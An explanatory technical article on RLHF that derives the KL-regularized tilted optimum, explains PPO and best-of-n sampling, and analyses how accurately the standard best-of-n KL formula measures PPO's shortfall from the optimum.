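# Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick for how far PPO falls short of the tilted optimum

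## The tilted optimum, PPO and best-of-n sampling

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their responses. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, now counts it as one stage in a longer training sequence. In its central step, an optimization algorithm, for many years usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the model's weights so that its responses score higher while the model stays near its starting point.

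In theory, this optimization has a known best solution, the tilted optimum. PPO only approximates it, and researchers usually can't measure directly how close PPO gets. Instead, they compare PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n often comes close to the tilted optimum, so it is a useful yardstick for PPO.

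### The reference policy and the reward model

A policy is a rule for producing responses. A language model is a policy in the sense that, given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before reinforcement learning. It has usually already been trained on example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

People find it easier to compare two responses than to write a perfect one, so developers collect comparisons and fit a second network, the reward model, to them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) details the standard statistical model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. The absolute level of a reward therefore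 has no meaning, because adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the fit nor the tilted optimum.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, and the quality it should predict is the gold reward. In experiments, the gold reward usually comes from a larger reward model instead of people. The objective, the optimum and PPO's shortfall are all defined by the proxy reward, whether or not it predicts the gold reward well.

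### KL divergence and the objective

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. Draw a response from the policy, take the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and average over many such draws:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Because it is computed over whole responses, small shifts in the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) add up over a long text. When there are many prompts, researchers also average over them.

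*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with two possible answers. The reference policy gives each with probability 1/2. The better answer earns a reward of 1 and the worse one 0. A new policy that picks the better answer three times out of four has a KL divergence from the reference of 0.75·log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25·log(0.25/0.5), or about 0.131 nats. A policy that always picks the better answer has a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.693 nats.

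Why measure this distance at all? If training maximized reward alone, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model. With an imperfect one there is a further danger, since a policy far from the reference can exploit the reward model's mistakes. The usual remedy, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied to language models early on, is to charge for distance:

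J(π) = E_π[ r(x,y) ] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the KL-regularized objective. Beta (β) is the amount of reward the objective subtracts for each nat of KL. At a beta of 0.1, an extra nat is worthwhile only if it adds at least 0.1 of reward. Some papers call this coefficient lambda, and others write 1/β where the formula above has β.

### The tilted optimum and the shortfall identity

The policy that maximizes J has a closed form:

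π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The tilted optimum multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β), then divides by a normalizing constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses. When β is 0.5 and one response scores one point higher than another, the tilt multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e², about 7.4. A response that the reference policy never produces stays at probability zero, so the tilt only reweights what the model could already write, as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) stresses.

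The proof takes a few lines, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) sets it out compactly. Fix a prompt and put both parts of the objective under one average:

J(π) = E_π[ r − β·log(π/π_ref) ]

Since r equals β·log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = β·E_π[ log( π_ref·exp(r/β) / π ) ]

By the definition of the tilted optimum, π_ref·exp(r/β) is the same thing as Z·π*. Substituting this gives

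J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is smallest, at zero, only when π and π* are identical. So π* is the unique maximizer, its value is β·log Z, and any other policy falls short of it by

J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π ‖ π*)

This equality is exact and holds for any policy, regardless of the algorithm that produced it, so PPO's shortfall on the objective is beta times its KL divergence from the tilted optimum, averaged over prompts. The result predates its use on language models. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states it for multi-step decision problems in general and credits papers from 2017 and 2020.

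Two different divergences are now in play, and they are easy to confuse. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the distance a policy has travelled from its starting point, and the objective charges for it. KL(π ‖ π*) is the distance that still separates it from the optimum. The two-answer example shows both, with beta set to 1:

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective J | KL from tilted optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
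| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.750 | 0.131 | 0.619 | 0.001 |
| Tilted optimum | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0.000 |
| Always the better answer | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.313 |

In each row the last two columns add up to log Z, which is 0.620. Always giving the better answer earns the most reward but scores lower on the objective than no training, because it raises the reward by half a point and the KL divergence by 0.693 nats.

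The tilted optimum π* also has the highest expected reward of any policy with the same KL divergence from the reference. A policy with the same KL divergence but a higher expected reward would have a higher J than π*, which contradicts π* maximizing J. Varying beta traces out a curve of these optima, called the reward–KL frontier.

With only two answers, any policy that favours the better one is the tilted optimum for some beta, so it lies on this frontier. With real responses, a policy can fall below the frontier by changing its wording in ways that don't affect the reward model's score, which adds KL but no reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make this point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* when they warn against using KL to measure how much optimization has taken place.

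Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tilted optimum as the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, a search for the distribution closest to that posterior among those the model can represent. On this reading, training can fail because the target is poor or because the model approximates a good target poorly. The comparison with best-of-n concerns the second kind of failure.

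### Why the optimum is hard to sample

Since beta and Z are fixed for a given problem, J is enough to rank two trained policies by their closeness to the optimum. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends J as a metric for that reason. But measuring how far either policy is from the optimum requires log Z or samples from π*.

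Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, too many to add up. An exact method avoids the sum by drawing a response from the reference policy, accepting it with probability proportional to exp(r/β), and trying again if it is rejected. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that the number of draws needed grows with the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any response. If that factor is 20,000, the method needs about 20,000 draws for each response it accepts.

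Another approach is to tilt one token at a time, weighting the reference policy's probability for each candidate token by the average of exp(r/β) over that policy's possible completions. Given exact averages, sampling takes time proportional to the length of the response, as *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) notes. But computing the averages is typically intractable too, and estimates can distort the final distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which a small relative error in the estimates causes a distortion that grows with the square root of the response's length.

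### PPO

PPO takes another route and adjusts the model's weights by trial and error. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to a language model, it repeats the following loop:

- The current policy generates a batch of responses, and the reward model scores them.
- For each token, the algorithm estimates an advantage: how much better the outcome was than a learned value function had predicted at that point.
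- Over several passes through the batch, gradient steps raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower that of tokens with a negative one.

Repeated passes over the same batch can push the policy too far, because the responses came from the policy before the update. PPO guards against this by clipping the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, typically removing any credit for changes beyond 0.8 or 1.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further in that round earns no more credit. In the original tests on seven robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with these limits and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

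Clipping limits how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself, but the total distance from the reference policy can still grow round after round. The KL penalty in the objective limits that total distance. Implementations apply it by subtracting β·log(π/π_ref) from the reward of each response. The penalty is optional, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most of their runs, relying on PPO itself to slow the drift. Such a run has no β to put into the shortfall identity, but it still has a KL divergence, so its reward can be compared with that of the best policy at the same divergence.

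PPO also has to use one set of weights for every prompt. The formula for π* applies to each prompt separately, and there may be no setting of the weights that reproduces it on all of them. PPO could therefore fall short of π* even with flawless training.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights. For each prompt, it draws n independent responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It searches separately for each prompt, so doing better on one prompt never makes it do worse on another.

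Best-of-n involves no training, but it still defines a policy, because it returns each response with a definite probability. Beirami and colleagues give that probability for the case where no two responses have the same reward. Let F be the probability that a single draw from the reference policy scores no higher than a response y, and F₋ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then returns y with probability Fⁿ − F₋ⁿ. In the two-answer example, it returns the better answer with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is 3/4 for n = 2, as in the table. Like a PPO policy, best-of-n therefore has an expected reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy, and a short formula in n bounds the divergence from above. Lambert defends comparing the two methods on this ground, even though only PPO changes the model.

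Best-of-n takes a lot of computation, because every answer requires n samples and n calls to the reward model for as long as the system is in use. PPO does most of its computation during training and afterwards needs only one response per prompt. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) also points out that extra samples bring diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues needed n = 60,000 to reach about 10 nats. That is far too many samples per answer for a chatbot, but it is manageable for a measurement on a fixed set of test prompts.

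Best-of-n can serve as a yardstick because it is close to the frontier. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved, in a simplified setting, that its distribution approaches that of the optimal policy at the same KL divergence. It can therefore stand in for an optimum that is too hard to sample. Gao and colleagues, who found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n, describe KL as a resource to be spent, and Lambert writes of a "KL budget". In those terms, comparing PPO with best-of-n means measuring how much reward PPO obtains for the KL it uses, and how much more it could have obtained with the same KL.

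## Drawing the best-of-n curve: reward and KL at each n

Each value of n gives one point on the best-of-n curve, with KL divergence on the horizontal axis and reward gain on the vertical axis. Researchers estimate the reward from samples, but they usually calculate the KL divergence from n alone with a short formula. This formula is very accurate for long free-form responses but can be badly wrong for short answers and pass/fail rewards.

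### Estimating the reward from one pool of responses

The obvious way to measure best-of-16 is to draw 16 responses, record the best score and repeat many times. Every repetition costs 16 responses, and best-of-32 needs a fresh set. Gao and colleagues used a cheaper method, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explained in 2022. It takes one pool of responses per prompt and reuses it for every n:

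1. Draw N responses to the prompt from the reference policy, where N is at least as large as the largest n on the planned curve.
2. Score them with the reward model and sort them from lowest to highest, so that the worst has rank 1 and the best has rank N.
3. For each n, take a weighted average of the scores, giving the response of rank i the weight C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n).
4. Average the results over all prompts, and subtract the value at n = 1 to get the reward gain over the reference policy.

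C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The weight on response i is the fraction of all n-response subsets of the pool in which it scores highest, since the other n−1 responses must all come from the i−1 ranked below it. The weighted average is therefore the mean best score over all the subsets. Each subset is a set of n independent draws from the reference policy, so the estimate is unbiased, or correct on average over many pools.

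Here is the calculation for a pool of five responses:

| Rank | Proxy reward | Weight at n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Estimated reward** | | **0.60** | **1.33** | **1.70** | **1.98** | **2.20** |

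Five responses make ten pairs. The top response wins all four of its pairs, the next one wins three, and so on, so the mean reward of best-of-2 is 0.1·0.2 + 0.2·0.5 + 0.3·1.1 + 0.4·2.2 = 1.33. The reward gain is 1.33 − 0.60 = 0.73.

Sampling from the pool with replacement would give 1.18 for best-of-2, which is too low because one time in five both draws would be the same response, and the maximum would be over one response instead of two.

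The same pool also yields a gold-reward curve. The ranks still come from the proxy reward, because best-of-n selects on it, but the average is over gold scores. Suppose the five responses, ordered from lowest to highest proxy reward, have gold scores of 0.1, −0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.7. The gold estimates for n = 1 to 5 are then 0.44, 0.68, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.70. They rise and then fall because the response with the highest proxy reward does not have the highest gold reward.

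At n = N, the estimate for each prompt rests on a single response, so the right-hand end of the curve is noisy. A pool several times larger than the largest n reduces the noise, but large pools take a lot of compute. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) went up to n = 12,500 on 1,000 prompts and used about 700 GPU hours.

A simple test of the code is to replace each score with its rank divided by N + 1. The estimator must then return exactly n/(n+1), whatever the pool size, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* shows. In the pool of five, best-of-2 gives 2/3. n/(n+1) is also the probability that the best of n independent draws beats one more draw, since all n + 1 are equally likely to score highest. Some papers plot this win rate on the vertical axis instead of the reward.

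### Deriving the KL formula

Suppose that no two responses have the same reward, and that every single response is so improbable that n draws practically never repeat one. Let F(y) be the quantile of response y, the probability that a draw from the reference policy scores below it. For best-of-n to return y, one of the n draws has to be y and the other n−1 all have to score lower. Any of the n draws can be the winner, so

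π_n(y) = n · π_ref(y) · F(y)^(n−1)

Dividing by π_ref(y) leaves the ratio n·F^(n−1), which Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) derive for continuous rewards in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) has the same expression. Under best-of-4, for example, a response at the top of the reward range is four times as likely as under π_ref, and a median response is half as likely (4 · 0.5³ = 0.5).

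The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-n returns:

KL = log n + (n−1) · E[log F]

Only the average of log F is still unknown. The quantile of a random reference response is uniform between 0 and 1, so the quantile of the best of n responses is the largest of n uniform numbers, which has density n·u^(n−1). Integrating by parts,

E[log F] = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1)·log u du = −1/n

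and therefore

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

OpenAI gives an intuition for the size of this number by comparing best-of-n with a policy that draws from the reference until a response lands in some chosen set. That policy's KL divergence from the reference is minus the log-probability of the set, which is log n if the set is the top 1/n of responses. Best-of-n is roughly the same but less strict, because it sometimes returns a response from below the top 1/n, and its KL is lower by almost one nat when n is large.

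| n | KL from the formula (nats) | Win rate against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

Once n is large, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats to the KL. The formula does not depend on the prompt, the language model or the reward model. Stretching or squeezing the reward scale doesn't change the KL either, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. The horizontal axis of the best-of-n curve can therefore be calculated without sampling, so it has no sampling noise. A trained policy has no such formula, and Gui and colleagues warn that estimating its KL from a finite sample can be extremely difficult.

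### How the formula spread

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gave the formula in a footnote, without a derivation, and used it to compare best-of-n with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts. Two years later OpenAI discussed the mathematics and added the condition that the distribution have "no point masses", meaning that no single outcome has a probability above zero. Later papers mostly left the condition out. Gao and colleagues computed KL "analytically" for all their best-of-n results, and Coste and colleagues presented the formula as the definition of best-of-n's KL.

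A language model gives positive probability to every response it can produce, so it never meets the condition, and the formula is never exact when n is above 1. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL and worked out how far it can exceed the true value.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Their proof represents the reference policy as a line from 0 to 1. The responses lie along the line from lowest to highest reward, and each occupies a segment as long as its probability. Drawing from the reference policy means picking a random point on the line and returning the response whose segment it lands in. Best-of-n picks n random points and returns the response whose segment contains the rightmost one.

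The position of the rightmost point has density n·u^(n−1), and its KL divergence from a uniform point is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. But the response depends only on which segment the point falls in, because each segment stands for a single text. The rightmost point also tends to fall towards the right-hand end of its segment, which doesn't change the response. The formula counts this shift, so it overestimates the KL divergence of the responses.

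In symbols, take a response whose segment runs from a to b. Its contribution to the true KL is

(bⁿ − aⁿ) · log[ (bⁿ − aⁿ) / (b − a) ]

and the same stretch of the line contributes this to the formula:

∫ₐᵇ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du

The difference is (bⁿ − aⁿ) times another KL divergence, between the position of the rightmost point within the segment and a uniform position within it. A KL divergence is never negative, so the formula's contribution is at least as large as the true one for every segment, and therefore in total. The difference approaches zero as the segments narrow.

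*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that this proof assumes a finite set of responses, each with a different reward. Mroueh (2024) proved the same bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* using the data processing inequality. Under this inequality, putting two random variables through the same procedure can't increase the KL divergence between them. Best-of-n's response and an ordinary reference response are both produced from a point on the line by the same procedure, so the divergence between the responses can't exceed the divergence between the points. Mroueh's version also covers tied rewards, as long as best-of-n chooses among tied responses in the same proportions as the reference policy.

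Beirami and colleagues' example with two equally likely answers shows how large the error can get. The true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula has no such ceiling:

| n | True KL (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 3.17 |

### How large the error is when responses repeat

Beirami and colleagues bound the error for a given prompt by

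formula − true KL ≤ 2n(n−1) · Σ π_ref(y)²

The sum is the probability that two independent draws from the reference policy are the same response. Because n draws contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, the bound equals four times the expected number of matching pairs. If the most likely response has probability δ, the sum is at most δ. When δ is one in a million, the error at n = 64 is below 0.01 nats. Long free-form responses are usually much less likely than that, and Gui and colleagues conclude that for them the KL is almost equal to the value the formula gives.

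The bound is loose when n is large, so a second result in the same paper is more useful there. It gives the part of the formula's error that comes from the highest-scoring response alone. Let ε be that response's probability under the reference policy, so that n draws contain it nε times on average. This part of the error becomes significant once the draws are likely to contain the response several times. For large n, it is about 0.03 nats when nε is 1, 0.29 nats when nε is 3 and 1.3 nats when nε is 10. Beyond that it grows like log(nε), because the true KL levels off at log(1/ε) while the formula keeps rising.

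The true KL can level off more than once. In one of Beirami and colleagues' constructed cases, four ordinary answers share nearly all the probability and a fifth, the best, has probability 1 in 10,000. The KL flattens early, stays flat while n grows into the thousands, and climbs again at around n = 10,000, when best-of-n begins to find the fifth answer.

To correct for repeats, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only one additional number, the reference policy's probability for the response that best-of-n returned. This is the product of its token probabilities. Writing it as ε again, the estimate is

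d_n(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [ log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] · log( [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] / ε )

The expression treats the returned response as the highest-scoring one, which occupies the last segment of the line. The second term is that segment's exact contribution to the KL, and the first is the formula's contribution for everything to its left. The estimate is close to log n − (n−1)/n when nε is small and close to log(1/ε) when nε is large, and it never exceeds the formula. In the two-answer example at n = 8, the estimate is 0.672 nats and the true value is 0.668.

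A single draw gives a noisy estimate, so the researcher averages d_n over many best-of-n draws and over prompts. The researcher can reuse the pool from the reward calculation, computing d_n for every response and averaging with the same weights C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n). The average can still be unreliable if a rare, high-scoring response appears in some pools but not others. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's expected value is never below the true KL. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of randomly generated test cases support the conjecture.

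They also tried the estimator on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with prompts chosen to show the contrast. For "What is the capital of France?", the formula already greatly overestimated the KL at n of about 20. The reward in this test was the response's probability under the reference model, so the most likely response wins and repeats are especially common. Rewarding short responses produced similar trends. The formula's error on the same prompts would probably be smaller with a learned reward model that prefers long and unusual answers.

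### When rewards tie: a pass/fail example

Ties cause the same error even if no text ever repeats. Suppose a program marks solutions to a maths problem as right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0), and the reference policy solves the problem 10% of the time. Even if it never writes the same solution twice, all correct solutions get the same reward, so best-of-n picks among them at random. Together they behave like one response with probability 0.1.

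With n = 8, at least one solution is correct with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Every correct solution has become 5.7 times as likely as before, and every wrong one has fallen to 0.48 times its earlier probability. The true KL is

0.57 · log(0.57/0.1) + 0.43 · log(0.43/0.9) ≈ 0.67 nats

The formula gives 1.20 nats, nearly twice the true KL. At n = 64, the success rate is 99.9% and the true KL is 2.29 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. The true KL never exceeds log 10, about 2.30 nats, however large n is.

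Beirami and colleagues' estimator doesn't fix this if it is given the probability of each text. It assumes that no two responses tie, and every individual solution is very improbable, so it returns the formula's 1.20. Giving it the probability of the whole group instead (0.1 for a correct solution, 0.9 for a wrong one) lowers the average to 0.72 nats, close to the true value. But with so few reward levels, it is simpler to calculate the KL directly as Σ s_g·log(s_g/p_g), where p_g is the share of reference responses with reward g and s_g is the share of best-of-n responses with that reward.

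This calculation has to be done prompt by prompt, because very different per-prompt success rates can give the same average. If the reference policy always solves 10% of the problems in a test set and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 10%, but best-of-n changes nothing on any prompt. The true KL is therefore zero at every n, while the formula still gives 1.20 nats at n = 8.

The true KL also depends on how the code breaks ties. If it returns the first correct solution drawn, the choice among correct solutions is random and the calculation above holds. If it returns the shortest correct solution, it ranks the tied responses by length, which raises the true KL, possibly as far as the formula's value, without adding reward.

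### What the error does to the comparison with PPO

Overstating the KL moves each point of the best-of-n curve to the right without changing its height. The curve then looks lower than it is at any given KL, which makes PPO's gap look smaller than it is.

In the pass/fail example, the error can even reverse the comparison. A PPO policy might solve the problem 57% of the time at a KL of 1.0 nats. On the curve drawn with the formula, 1.0 nats falls between n = 6 and n = 7, where best-of-n succeeds about 49% of the time, so PPO seems to be 8 points ahead. But best-of-11 has an actual KL of only 0.99 nats and succeeds 69% of the time, so PPO is 12 points behind.

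Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published best-of-n curves conservative. Correcting the formula's error would only lower best-of-n's KL, so the error can't explain why *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and Gao and colleagues found that PPO used more KL than best-of-n.

### Choosing between the formula and the estimator

For long, open-ended responses with a real-valued reward, the formula is accurate enough at the values of n that most experiments use. If no two responses to a prompt in the pool have the same score, the error is likely to be small for any n well below N.

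The estimator is needed when the pool contains repeated texts, which are common with short factual answers, translations of simple sentences, and models that have lost most of their variety in earlier training. When different texts have the same score, as with pass/fail checks or ratings from 1 to 5, the direct calculation from the fraction of responses at each reward level is better than either. Rounding can also create ties, so the reward model's scores are best kept at full precision.

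Many test sets mix these cases. A set of chat prompts may include both essay questions and requests for a single name, but the formula assigns them all the same KL. The researcher can instead compute the KL for each prompt with the method that suits it, then average the results. If only the formula is practical, a measured PPO shortfall is still informative because the true gap is at least as large, but an apparent tie or PPO lead is inconclusive until it is rechecked with a corrected KL.

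## How close the best-of-n curve comes to the tilted optimum

Best-of-n and the tilted optimum both raise the probability of high-scoring responses, but by different amounts. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability under the reference policy by n·F^(n−1), where F is the response's reward quantile. The tilted optimum multiplies it by exp(r/β)/Z. Best-of-n therefore depends only on the order of the rewards, while the optimum also depends on their size. Doubling the top response's score without changing the order would change only the optimum.

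The share of the reward gain that best-of-n loses by ignoring the size of reward differences depends on how the reference policy's rewards are distributed. The loss is zero or a few per cent for some common distributions and a third for others. It can be larger on a test set whose prompts differ widely in how much their rewards vary.

### Reward distributions where the two agree

With pass/fail rewards and random tie-breaking, the best-of-n curve matches the tilted optimum's exactly. Both methods raise the total probability of the correct responses and leave the proportions among them unchanged, so they can differ only in how much they raise that total. In the earlier example, best-of-8 raises the success rate from 10% to 57%, and the tilted optimum with β = 0.40 gives the same distribution.

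With continuous rewards, exact agreement needs a special shape. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, for a single prompt, the two distributions coincide only if the rewards have a ceiling b and the distance below it follows an exponential distribution. In that case

F(r) = exp((r − b)/s)

where s is the average distance below the ceiling. Raising F to the power n−1 gives a multiple of exp((n−1)·r/s), which is the optimum's weight when β = s/(n−1). Every n then corresponds to some β, and the whole best-of-n curve lies on the frontier.

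### Uniform, normal and skewed rewards

Suppose the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. The best of four has an expected reward of 4/5, at a KL of log 4 − 3/4 = 0.636 nats. The tilted optimum with β = 0.203 has the same KL and an expected reward of 0.804. The reference policy's average is 0.5, so the improvement is 0.300 for best-of-4 and 0.304 for the optimum. At n = 64, the expected rewards at equal KL differ by about two millionths.

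Normal rewards leave a larger gap. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) moves its mean up by SD²/β and leaves its standard deviation (SD) unchanged. The KL of this shift is (SD/β)²/2, so

optimal gain = SD·√(2·KL)

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that no policy can do better in a model with independent normal rewards. They start from an inequality that holds for every t above zero:

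t · gain ≤ KL + log E_ref[ exp(t·(r − mean)) ]

For normal rewards the last term is t²·SD²/2, so dividing by t gives gain ≤ KL/t + t·SD²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/SD, where it equals SD·√(2·KL).

The best of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 SDs above the mean, while the tilted optimum with the same KL, 0.636 nats, averages 1.13 SDs above it. Best-of-4 also narrows the distribution to 0.70 times its original SD. The narrowing adds KL but no reward, so best-of-4 gets only 91% of the optimal gain.

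The table gives best-of-n's gain as a share of the optimal gain at the same KL, for several reward distributions:

| Rewards under the reference policy | n = 4 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential tail below a ceiling | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Normal | 91% | 93% | 94% |
| Exponential tail upwards from a floor | 68% | 75% | 80% |

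In the last row, most responses score near the floor and a few score far above the rest. The optimum gives those few extra weight because they score so highly, but best-of-n weights responses only by rank.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) plots an example of the same effect with three responses, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the middle response from 20% to 50%, although it is only slightly better than the worst one, and the top response from 5% to 19%. At the same KL, the tilted optimum leaves the middle response at 19% and raises the top one to 34%. Its expected reward is 0.318, against 0.239 for best-of-4 and 0.086 for the reference policy, so best-of-4 achieves 66% of the optimal gain. The share rises to 83% at n = 16 and 99% at n = 50, by which point best-of-n nearly always finds the top response.

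Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), in *AdaBoN*, examined reward distributions for 12 pairs of language model and reward model. Most were smooth, with a few peaks, and some were skewed. The direction of the skew matters. If most responses score close to a ceiling, best-of-n should be nearly optimal, but with a long upper tail it could lose a fifth of the gain or more. A histogram of scores for a few dozen prompts is a quick way to check which row a reward model resembles.

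A small gap in reward doesn't mean that the two distributions are alike. The shortfall identity from the first section, applied to two policies with the same KL from the reference, becomes

reward gap = β · KL(best-of-n ‖ tilted optimum)

For normally distributed rewards, this divergence is 0.11 nats at n = 4, 0.44 at n = 64 and 0.67 at n = 1,000. As n grows, best-of-n gets a larger share of the optimal reward, but its distribution moves further from the optimum. Best-of-n therefore approximates the optimum's reward better than it approximates the optimum's typical responses.

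### What the proofs assume

The best-known theoretical support for the yardstick is the result in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. It makes two assumptions: the model chooses each token independently of the ones before it, and the reward is a sum of scores for individual tokens. Let m be the length of the response and let n grow as exp(m·δ), with δ fixed. Then

KL(best-of-n ‖ tilted optimum) / m → 0 as m → ∞

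The limit concerns the divergence per token, so the total divergence can keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than response length. For normal rewards it grows without bound, though very slowly. The required n also rises quickly with length. At 0.02 nats per token, a 200-token response needs an n of about 55, and a 2,000-token response needs more than 10^17.

The same paper reports a numerical test that doesn't use long sequences. For random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum was at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The 0.01 figure may be partly due to the choice of rewards, which were logarithms of randomly generated probabilities. If those probabilities came from uniform random numbers, the rewards would have an exponential tail below a ceiling, the shape that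 gives exact agreement.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, from October 2026, drops the assumption of independent tokens. It allows each token to depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, and the reward to be a sum of scores for neighbouring stretches of text. The per-token divergence still goes to zero. The language model is more realistic, but the assumption about rewards is still restrictive. For example, a reward that depends on whether an essay's conclusion follows from its opening isn't a sum of local scores.

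Gui and colleagues don't assume long responses or additive rewards, but they measure win rate against the reference policy instead of expected reward. A response's expected win rate is its quantile, and quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1 for any continuous reward, so the uniform example covers all such rewards. Best-of-n's win rate is always within one percentage point of the best possible at the same KL, and the gap is largest at n = 2. The optimum here is tilted by quantile, while PPO usually aims for the policy tilted by reward.

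Two variants of best-of-n come closer to the tilted optimum. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). As *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* sets out, it becomes ordinary best-of-n when β goes to zero with n fixed, and the tilted optimum when n grows with β fixed. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

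KL(tilted optimum ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ sinh²(1/(2β)) / n

With n = 1,000, the bound is 0.04 nats at β = 0.2 but 5.5 nats at β = 0.1, which is too loose to be useful. The bound is thus weakest when β is small, where soft best-of-n is most like ordinary best-of-n. The divergence also takes its arguments in the opposite order from the one in the shortfall identity, so multiplying it by β doesn't give the shortfall.

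Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, randomize n instead. Their best-of-Poisson method draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and returns the best of that many responses. Averaging over the random number turns the power of F into an exponential:

weight on a response = (μF + 1) · exp(μ(F − 1))

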